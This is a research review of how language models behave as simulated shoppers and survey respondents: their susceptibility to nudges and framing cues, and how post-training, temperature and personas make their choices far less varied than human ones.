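Nudges had a larger effect on eight models than on people and a smaller effect on nine. Cherep and colleagues write that the models' biases exceed human susceptibility on every dimension they measured, but for nudges this is true of only about half the models. The effect was 1.4 points for Llama 4 Maverick and −4.0 for GPT-4o Mini, neither significantly different from zero. The human estimate is rough because it comes from 30 people and only just reached statistical significance.

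The reasoning model o3 seemed resistant to nudges in the ordinary trials, where it nearly always chose the higher-rated product. But when ratings and prices were equal, the nudge shifted its choices by 48 points. A small nudge effect may therefore only mean that another factor had already determined the choice. GPT-4.1 Nano was very decisive but almost completely unresponsive, because it almost always chose the product shown first, whatever the ratings, prices or nudges.

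### Does reasoning protect against nudges?

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested in September 2026 how nudges affect agents that operate a website by looking at the page and clicking. The agents shopped in a simulated grocery store and chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. The researchers collected 21,600 choices from six OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, each with reasoning switched off or set to high.

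In one condition, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. In another, it presented one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the target for half of the agents, so preferences for particular products would cancel out, and agents would choose the target 50% of the time on average if the cue had no effect.

| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
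|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | about 92% | about 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | about 96% | about 98% |

Both nudges had very large effects, which a high starting rate cannot explain because the design was balanced. Reasoning roughly halved the odds that an agent kept the preselected product. It raised the odds of choosing the product with the satisfied customers by about 70%, although the rate rose only from 96% to 98%.

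The difference may arise because a preselected box gives little information about a product, while high customer satisfaction is a reason to buy it. An agent that thinks for longer could sensibly discount the box and give more weight to customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on a psychological theory that distinguishes automatic from reflective thinking.

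The models behind these averages also differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so with reasoning the default no longer had any visible effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction cue 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. The two Claude models reached 100% in some conditions, where the test could not detect a stronger reaction.

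Halimeh and colleagues adapted a German experiment from 2021 and note that their agents were more responsive than its participants. But they translated the materials into English, rebuilt the shop and did not run the new version with people, so they had no matched human sample. The experiment is strong evidence that these agents react to nudges, but much weaker evidence of how much more they react than people do.

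### Treats and practical purchases

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov examined a subtler kind of cue in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026). Consumer research distinguishes *hedonic* purchases, made for pleasure, from *functional* ones, made to get a job done. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. A neutral prompt contained only a sentence like "I need a chef's knife". Other prompts added either a hedonic cue, such as saying that the buyer had recently earned a small reward, or a functional one, such as saying that this was an ordinary purchase with no special reason.

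All 12 models chose the premium product more often with hedonic cues than with functional ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. Presenting the purchase as a treat rather than a practical choice raised the rate of premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account raised it by only 36%.

With a neutral prompt, models chose the premium product at a rate that was, on average, 2.8 times closer to their rate with a hedonic cue than to their rate with a functional cue. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model chooses the premium product 70% of the time with a hedonic cue, 60% with a neutral prompt and 32% with a functional cue. The hedonic cue accounts for 10 points of the 38-point gap, and the functional cue for the other 28. The models already leaned towards the premium product, so most of the gap came from functional cues making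 them less likely to choose it.

A researcher who tested only the hedonic cue against the neutral prompt would therefore call the models fairly insensitive, while one who tested only the functional cue would call them very sensitive. Without the neutral prompt, a researcher could easily misattribute the premium purchases to the hedonic cue.

Cues also mattered most when a model was undecided without them. Sun and colleagues measured certainty as the difference between the model's internal scores for the two products under the neutral prompt, and found that cues moved the model less when this difference was larger. Similarly, nudges could move o3's shopping choices much further when ratings and prices were equal.

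The models' choices moved in the direction that the theory predicts for people, but probably not for the same reasons. According to the theory, a hedonic context makes people care less about price and more about quality. Sun and colleagues tested this in ten models by varying the premium product's price and quality, and found both predicted changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Reasoning left the effect on choices unchanged in two Qwen 3 models and increased it in two others.

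As in the grocery study, there was no matched human experiment. The human predictions come from the theory and earlier research, so the direction of the effects in models and humans can be compared, but not their size.

### Staying with the status quo

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, February 2026) included matched human participants. In its experiment, 1,100 people talked to a chatbot and then made a decision about a road safety budget, an investment or a university job. *Status quo bias* is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs. Some participants learned that one of the two options was the status quo, for example that they already worked at College A.

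The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked it to make the decision that the participant had faced, at temperature 0. They used three prompts. In the first, they told the model only that it was a participant in a study. In the second, they asked it to answer as naturally as in everyday life, and in the third, they told it to be highly susceptible to biases, including status quo bias.

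The table gives the published effect sizes after a simple conversation. They are in Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. It is 0 when the proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other is 100%.

| Decision | People | Participant | Natural | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
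| University job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that GPT-4.1 reproduced the human pattern under the first two prompts, showing a bias in the budget and job decisions but not in the investment decision. They also conclude that it exaggerated the bias under the third prompt. On these figures, the effect for the job decision was about six times as large in GPT-4.1 as in humans, even when the model was not instructed to be biased.

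But the published human choice shares do not support this reading of the effect sizes. In the investment decision, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk option when it was the status quo, and 22% chose it when the high-risk option was. That is a large status quo effect, with an h of about 1.1 rather than the published 0.08. The published human effect sizes match a comparison of how often people kept the status quo in the two versions (74% when it was the moderate-risk option and 78% when it was the high-risk one). That comparison gives an h of zero whenever people keep the status quo equally often in both versions, however strong the bias.

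This makes the model's 2.78 for the university job ambiguous. It means one rate was practically 100% and the other practically 0%. If the researchers compared the same rates for GPT-4.1 as for people, the model almost always chose the same college, whether or not it already worked there. That would be a fixed preference with no status quo bias. If they instead compared how often it chose College A in each version, it almost always stayed where it was, which would be close to the strongest possible status quo bias. GPT-4.1 was more extreme than people in either case, but we can't tell from the effect size whether it was reacting to the cue.

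### Weaker and reversed biases

Models can amplify a human bias, reduce or correct it, or show the opposite one. Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025) found each of these outcomes in *How human is the machine?*, which reports ten experiments on well-documented consumer biases, with 66,000 conversations in total. Answers to the same or similar prompts also differed between models, between research groups, and within one model over time.

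*A Warning for AI Biases at Work* (2024) reports six experiments of this kind with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which show how far two models can diverge. One used the "Linda problem", in which people tend to judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-4 gave the biased answer 98.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 8.5%. GPT-4 also showed a reversed bias in an experiment on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. GPT-3.5 showed a reversed bias in an experiment on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it.

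Another of the experiments tested whether wording affects people's willingness to take risks. GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 85% of the time and GPT-4 3% of the time. Both models received the same materials, so the wording cannot account for the 82-point difference.

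## How does training concentrate a model's choices on one option?

A gap like the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 must come from the models themselves. The longest stage of training teaches a network to predict text, and later stages change which replies it gives and how often. Researchers nearly always find that choices are more concentrated after these later stages than before them, but they have only partly worked out which aspect of the training is responsible.

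### From text predictor to assistant

In *pretraining*, a network processes trillions of words and word pieces, and developers adjust it to predict each one from the text before it. The scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. If 65% of sentences with a certain beginning continue with "tea" and 35% with "coffee", the network scores best by giving the two words exactly those probabilities. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions and may answer a request by writing more requests. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues point out in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025) that a base model also reproduces the prejudice and false information in its training text, which gives developers another reason to train it further.

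The next stage is *instruction tuning*, in which developers continue the training on examples of requests and good replies, usually with the same scoring rule. If the examples contain only one reply to a request, the model scores best by giving that reply all the probability. If they answer the same question with "tea" 65 times and "coffee" 35 times, it scores best by giving "tea" a probability of 65% and "coffee" 35%. So instruction tuning doesn't have to concentrate the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on examples can end up either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

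Most developers then use *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters pick the better of two replies, and developers fit a *reward model* that predicts their picks. They then train the language model to produce replies with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the *reference model*, usually the instruction-tuned version it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution.

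Reasoning models usually go through a further training stage, in which an automatic check determines the reward, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Any probability the model gives to wrong answers lowers its expected reward.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how far RLHF should concentrate a model's replies if it works perfectly. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B, and a proportion p of raters prefers A. The reward model gives the replies scores r(A) and r(B), and predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

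1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the equation that Ge and colleagues fitted to choices between gambles, with the scale set to 1. The prediction equals p when the difference in reward equals the raters' log-odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1−p))

Now let q be the trained model's probability of giving reply A, and q₀ the reference model's probability. Training looks for the q that maximises

q·r(A) + (1−q)·r(B) − β·D

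The first two terms add up to the average reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving:

D = q·ln(q/q₀) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−q₀))

At the best q, the derivative of the whole expression is zero:

r(A) − r(B) − β·[ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(q₀/(1−q₀))] = 0

Replacing the difference in reward with the raters' log-odds and rearranging gives the result:

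q/(1−q) = q₀/(1−q₀) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

The trained model's odds are the raters' odds, raised to the power 1/β, times the reference model's odds. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is typically between 10 and 100.

If the reference model has no preference between the replies, its odds are 1 to 1, and the trained model's odds depend only on the raters' odds and β. When 80% of raters prefer A, the raters' odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, the trained model's odds are 4 to the power of 10, or 1,048,576 to 1. When 55% prefer A, the raters' odds are about 1.22 to 1 and the trained model's are about 7.4 to 1, so it chooses A about 88% of the time.

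| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

At a β of 0.01, even the 55% majority would produce odds of more than 500 million to 1. If raters are split exactly evenly, training doesn't change the odds, whatever the value of β.

In log-odds, the equation gives the trained model's preference as the reference model's preference plus 1/β times the raters' preference. So 1/β works like the scale in the gambling studies, except that it multiplies only the raters' preference and leaves the reference model's unchanged. For example, suppose the reference model gives reply B rather than reply A 90% of the time, and β is 0.1. If 55% of raters preferred A, the trained model would give A only about 45% of the time, but if 80% preferred it, the trained model would give A nearly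 every time.

Researchers disagree about which part of the procedure reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. The equation is compatible with both accounts. A weaker penalty makes the concentration worse, so the pressure to concentrate must come from the reward. But the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model and also keeps the replies varied, so developers who lower β to let the model learn more from raters also give up variety.

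### What the derivation idealises

The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best possible q for every prompt. Real training stops earlier, and one network has to handle all prompts, so the actual concentration could be much weaker than in the table. With more than two replies, Slocum and colleagues also have to assume that a single score per reply can describe the raters' preferences. That assumption fails if most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

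The meaning of p matters even more for simulation, because raters judge which reply is better for an assistant to give rather than which coffee maker they would choose for themselves. If 55% of shoppers would buy the coffee maker with the badge, the share of raters who would prefer a reply that picks it may be different. Few raters may have compared two such replies, and if so, the language model's choice depends on how it generalises from other comparisons.

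Concentrating on the majority's choice can make a model a better assistant. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Amplifying the majority reduces such error, as taking a vote would. But when the minority really holds a different view, amplifying the majority makes the simulated population less accurate.

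### The same models before and after tuning

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared base and tuned versions of three models. They asked each version to pick an answer at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated the request 200 times for each of five such targets. They scored the answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers A when the target is 70/30 scores 0.30.

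| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen did about as badly as possible on two targets, giving the same side of a fair coin and the same digit from 1 to 5 nearly every time. All three base versions also missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. However, the tuned Llama matched the 70/30 target better than its base version did (0.02 against 0.15).

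Mistral's result shows that the effect does not require RLHF. The model's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, but no RLHF stage. Mistral's distance from the targets still more than doubled.

Because base models follow instructions poorly, Jang and colleagues gave them three worked examples and gave the tuned models an ordinary chat prompt. This difference in prompts could explain part of the gap, so they ran a second test with the same prompt throughout. They calculated how tuning had changed the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and added varying amounts of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it. The average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85 and then to 0.95.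 OLMo-2, whose developers publish every training stage, showed a similar but smaller rise.

OLMo-2's distance rose at each stage of training, from 0.236 as a base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after training with automatically checked answers. More training does not by itself cause this increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on trillions of words and symbols, mostly code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's.

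Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the same kind of change without sampling. He asked models for a random whole number in a given range and calculated the exact probability of every possible answer, so an unlucky run of samples cannot explain the results. In all 15 pairs where both the base and tuned models gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, where the greatest possible distance from uniform is 0.967, Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 to 0.966 after tuning and gave 17 with a probability of almost exactly 1. The smallest change was in SmolLM2, from 0.145 to 0.260. However, the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and Ansari used one main prompt.

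People don't choose uniformly in such tasks either. In older studies that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit from 0 to 9 said 7. Distance from uniform therefore shows that tuning concentrates a model's answers, but not that it moves them further from human ones. Similarly, questions with correct answers show that tuning damages calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models and found worse calibration in the tuned version in all ten comparisons.

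### Which option gains

Tuning can change which option a model favours, so it does more than exaggerate the base model's preferences. In Ansari's data for numbers from 1 to 30, the base model's favourite stayed the favourite in just three of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 most often before tuning, with a probability of 18%, and afterwards gave 15 with a probability of 99%. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten models and less likely in five.

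The equation for RLHF makes this less surprising. The base models were often close to uniform, so there was little existing preference for tuning to preserve, and a slight preference picked up during tuning could determine the choice. Nobody knows where such preferences for numbers came from, because the developers' tuning data is mostly not public. Some tendencies recurred across models. For example, the tuned models almost never gave multiples of ten, whereas the base models gave them about as often as other numbers.

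Raters may also systematically prefer conventional replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that raters tend to favour replies that are already likely under a base model, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn this one too. This preference might help explain why the digital soft-drink buyers chose famous brands too often, although that study did not test it.

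In strategic games, tuning moves predictions towards what game theory recommends. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared the probabilities from 120 pairs of base and tuned models with 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons, and the result held when both models received identical prompts. But the tuned model did better in single-round games (57 of 71 pairs) and in choices between lotteries (62 of 90).

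Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning favours behaviour that people approve of or that textbooks recommend. People come fairly close to this in a single round, but over several rounds they retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. In the single-round games, the tuned models' predictions were indeed closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The correlations are weak evidence about decisiveness, because a model whose probabilities ran from 0.90 to 0.95 while human rates ran from 40% to 60% could still have a perfect correlation.

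Lyman and colleagues studied attitudes, where approval probably matters most. They compared base and aligned versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral, where "aligned" covers both instruction tuning and training on preferences. In their first study, the models completed a statement by someone who belongs to one group and likes, dislikes or is neutral about another, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans. Each model completed one statement for each of the 450 combinations.

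The base models gave an opinion consistent with the stated attitude nearly 80% of the time, and the aligned models did so nearly 20 percentage points less often. A third of the prompts stated a dislike of the group, and about a third of the base models' replies contained something negative about it, compared with about 9% of the aligned models' replies. The aligned models also refused more often, and almost a quarter of their replies contained remarks in the voice of an AI assistant, even though the prompt told them not to respond as one.

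The gap in consistency was widest when the person disliked the group, small when the person liked it, and slightly reversed when the person was neutral. Most of the differences shrank or disappeared when the question was about cargo shorts instead of people. But some of the largest differences appeared on a harmless topic, people grouped by favourite colour, where the aligned models were much less likely to give an opinion.

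In the second study, Lyman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds of 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words for Democrats and four for Republicans, then compared the models' lists with theirs. They excluded one pair of models that mostly gave a single word. The base models' lists were more negative than the human lists, and the aligned models' lists were more positive. The aligned models were closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, but further from them in how often they used extreme words. The aligned models also described the two parties in more equal terms than people did. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is better in general.

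The study collected open-ended replies and ran most prompts only once per model, so it can't show whether alignment made repeated answers more alike. It does show that tuning can shift the average answer in a particular direction. If the target option is the kinder or more respectable one, that shift alone could raise its choice share.

### Reward, single answers or reasoning?

The best causal evidence concerns the reward stage. Slocum and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model several times, changing only how strongly the training rewarded varied output. With the standard setting, the model's probabilities on two multiple-choice benchmarks became less well calibrated than before this stage. With a stronger reward for variety, they became better calibrated than before, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the training objective must have caused the difference. The questions had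 correct answers, however, so the size of the effect on consumer choices could be quite different.

Imitating one good reply per request is a plausible cause of the concentration, but the evidence for it is less direct. Jang and colleagues showed, in a test with the weights, that the changes made in tuning cause the concentration, including in OLMo-2 after instruction tuning alone. However, those changes cover everything the model learned in tuning, such as format, tone and obedience, and the researchers say they did not isolate a component.

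*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives more detail on the role of the examples. The study followed three lines of Olmo 3, all built from the same base model, and measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks that included summaries, stories, mathematics and questions about values.

| Line of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
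|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. The Think line learned to reason from examples from only two other models, and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model, trained on examples from more sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety before DPO removed much of it again. This suggests that narrow examples caused the loss, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they contained reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the loss "co-varies" with the data.

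Reinforcement learning can preserve most of a model's variety. The developers of the RL-Zero line skipped the examples and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which kept 93% of its variety. One likely reason is that an automatic check gives the same reward to every correct answer, so it creates no preference among them. Reinforcement learning can still narrow the replies sharply when one method of solving a problem works best. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct line's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

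Training reduces variety partly by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one programming benchmark, only 38% of the lost variety was narrowing among correct solutions, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. When two products are equally good, choosing either one is not a mistake, so any narrowing is a loss of variety among good options.

Reasoning training has the weakest support as a separate cause. The reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' pairs were generally more decisive than their counterparts, but their training differed in more than one respect. When Karouzos and colleagues prevented the Think models from reasoning before they answered, the answers became less accurate but hardly more varied. But Foster found that turning reasoning on made Nemotron pick the likelier letter far more consistently. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model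 can work out which letter is likelier but can't calculate a best summary or story. If so, reasoning while answering would make a model more decisive mainly on questions like the gambles, and the narrowing on other tasks would come from earlier training.

Researchers cannot repeat these comparisons on most of the models they use as simulated respondents because, as Shapira and colleagues note, closed models have no public base version. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing calibration figures from before and after tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such figures.

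## How do personas, prompts and sampling settings narrow the answers?

Researchers using a finished model cannot change its training, but they choose the sampling settings, the persona and the wording of the question. Personas and wording can narrow the answers further, and more random sampling does not bring back the differences between people.

### What temperature does

When a model chooses between two options, A and B, the difference between its scores for them is its log-odds of choosing A. The temperature T divides that difference before the model samples an answer:

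P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the score for A minus the score for B. Suppose it is 2:

| Temperature | Log-odds after division | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| 0 (always take the likeliest answer) | – | 100% |

Two researchers could therefore ask the same model the same question at different temperatures and report choice shares of 73% and 98%. Like the scale in the gambling studies, 1/T in this formula multiplies any existing preference.

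That also limits what a higher temperature can do. If the model favours A, its chance of choosing A approaches 50% as the temperature rises but never falls below it, so no setting will match people who mostly prefer B. A moderate increase also doesn't undo the near-certainty that tuning can produce. In the idealised calculation for RLHF, an 80% majority among raters became odds of about a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts those odds to about a thousand to one, and the model still picks A 99.9% of the time. Much higher temperatures also make every irrelevant word in the vocabulary more likely, so more of the replies become unusable. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, no longer let users change the temperature.

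Even when a temperature setting produces the right choice share, it does so by adding variation within each persona, and the missing variation is between people. Suppose 65 out of 100 people always choose the coffee maker with the badge and 35 never do. With d at 2, a temperature of about 3.2 would match that total by giving every simulated person a 65% chance of choosing it. The 35 real people who passed over the badge may distrust advertising, and would probably also pass over a product labelled "recommended". The simulated people who passed over it did so by chance, so their choice doesn't help predict their next answer.

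### When every persona gets its typical answer

Personas may be a better source of variety because each simulated respondent starts from a different description, but this depends on how the model uses the description. If 65% of people with a certain profile choose the target, a model that imitates a random member of the group would choose it 65% of the time, while a model that gives the group's most typical answer would choose it every time.

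The model's average across a whole population depends on how much people's choices differ between profiles. Suppose 75% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group choose the target. The human average is 65%, but the model chooses the target 100% of the time because most people in both groups choose it. If the rates were 90% and 40%, the human average would still be 65%, but the model would choose the target only for the first group, or 50% of the time.

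Short personas are therefore the most likely to produce near-unanimity. As a rough calculation, suppose 65% of people choose a particular option, and the details in a persona explain 5% of the variation in that choice. The share choosing it would then typically differ from 65% by about 11 points among people who fit a given persona. If these shares followed a bell curve, the option would have a majority in about 92% of persona groups, and a model that always gave the group's majority answer would choose it 92% of the time. With personas that explain 19% of the variation, the figure would be about 76%.

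### How strongly a persona determines the answer

The 19% comes from the study by Suchecki and Florès, which tested whether models do answer this way. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions about politics, trust, religion and similar matters on behalf of their 14,000 European participants, 500 from each of 28 countries. For each question, they then used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 persona attributes, separately for the people and each model.

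A regression's R² is the share of the variation in a set of answers that it predicts. Since the models' answers varied less than people's overall, the researchers converted everything to human units:

explained variance = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

| Source | Total variance | Explained by the persona | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
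| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.615 | 0.468 | 0.147 |

The persona accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. A narrow spread of answers cannot explain this, because in these units it would lower the variation that the persona accounts for. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*, meaning that the description determines the model's answer much more strongly than it determines the answer of the person described.

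People may give careless or changeable answers, which no regression could predict. For this noise to fully explain why people are less predictable than GPT-5-mini on the typical question, it would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in human answers, far more than surveys of this kind usually contain.

The models' answers were also closer to what the participant's profile predicted than to what the participant actually said. They correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the real participant's answers, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the answers the regression predicted from the profile. People's own answers correlated with those predictions at 0.44.

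But a model's estimate of the typical human answer can be wrong. Averaged across questions, Gemini's mean answer was 0.44 standard deviations from the human mean, and GPT-5-mini's was 0.50. Before the researchers removed these shifts, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the expected human answer than real people's answers were. Both models overstated people's interest in politics, their confidence that they could influence it and their worry about climate change.

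The answers narrowed most on the question about interest in politics. 33% of people answered "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. A fifth of people's answers were "not at all interested", compared with about one in a thousand of the models'. Across all 15 questions, the most common answer made up an average of 30% of human replies and about 46% of each model's.

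Personas don't always narrow the range, though. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona alone produced more variation in both models (1.22 in human units) than there was among people in total. Both models tied this answer closely to how important the persona found following rules, so rule-followers and others came out much further apart than they really are. In general, the models gave most weight to the personal value closest in meaning to the question. For example, how much the persona valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, against 14% for people, for whom country mattered most.

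The prompt may have encouraged this, because it always listed the 21 values directly before the question, and the researchers did not try another order. The questions also had four to eleven possible answers. On an eleven-point scale, a model can express a mild lean by answering 6, but in a choice between two products it has to pick one, so it is an inference that over-determination leads to near-unanimous choices.

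Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again did not fill the gap, because the variation between its repeated answers equalled only 12% of people's unexplained variation. But that was about two thirds of the model's own unexplained variation, so most of what the persona did not determine could have been noise between calls.

### Hiding part of the persona

To test whether the attributes drive the answers, Suchecki and Florès identified the three that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, then asked 1,000 personas again without them. For life satisfaction, these were household income, health and main activity. One version of the prompt left out the three attributes, and another listed each as "not recorded".

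The variation explained by the persona fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230 when the lines were missing and 0.219 when they read "not recorded". These two results are close, so the drop must come from the lost information rather than the shorter prompt.

With vaguer profiles, the most common answer's average share rose from 45% to 55%, and for life satisfaction it rose by more than 26 points. We would expect this if the model gives the typical answer for each profile, since vaguer profiles leave fewer distinct answers to give. A few questions showed the opposite pattern. On interest in politics, the answers became somewhat more varied, and education became the best predictor.

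GPT-5-mini also relied more heavily on the remaining attributes. These 28 attributes explained 0.184 of the variation when the model could see all 31, and up to 0.230 when the other three were hidden. The increase made up for only 14% to 19% of what the hidden attributes had contributed. So a researcher would not be able to tell from the answers that the persona lacked the most relevant facts.

Longer personas do not clearly solve the problem. In a separate analysis of the Twin-2K-500 twins, Florès found an accuracy of 0.765 when the prompt contained only demographic details and 0.757 when it contained 500 of the person's own answers.

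Suchecki and Florès write that earlier research makes RLHF a plausible cause of the low variety, but they advise against attributing all of it to RLHF. Their study tested only finished models, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining, later tuning and the prompt. They recommend comparing base and tuned versions of the same model, and cite one such comparison, by Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026), in which base models came closer than tuned ones to the spread of answers in an American opinion panel.

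### From "correct answers" to a test–retest audit

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the materials of 14 psychology studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project. They ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1 and expected the randomness to supply the variation between participants. In six studies, they could not carry out the planned analysis because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question.

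Park and colleagues asked a language model to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. It chose the kiss in all 520 runs, while people in Many Labs 2 split 51 to 49. In all 1,030 runs of a trolley question, it said that pushing a large man in front of the trolley to save five others was impermissible, while 17% of people considered it permissible. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and morality as if they had a correct answer. Giving the model personas with random combinations of age, race, religion, education and other traits did not change its trolley answer in any of 982 runs.

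That model is long out of date, but newer models also give highly repeatable answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) audits 37 models using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey has 68 statements about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, which people rate on five- or seven-point scales. To measure repeatability, the researchers had 31 of the models fill it in 20 times for each of 30 personas.

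The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between respondents rather than from changes between repeats. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three other models, with a median of 0.87. The published figure for people is 0.78, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded it. This comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research and people's circumstances can change between two surveys.

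A high intraclass correlation also does not require much variety. A model that always gave one persona a 3.0 and another a 3.1 would score close to 1. The models used the scales narrowly. Within one questionnaire, a person's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on average, compared with 0.79 for the models. From one respondent to the next, the typical model's ratings of a statement about work performance varied 55% as much as people's. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the midpoint more often, so their answers were concentrated around a middle option that a two-option task does not have.

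*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, corrected how the audit scored negatively worded statements. The correction changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion that they cannot replace human samples. The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", a new type of model that removes the sampling step by returning a probability for each point on the scale instead of a written answer. Averaged over 100 respondents, these probabilities came much closer to the human spread of answers than single rounded answers did.

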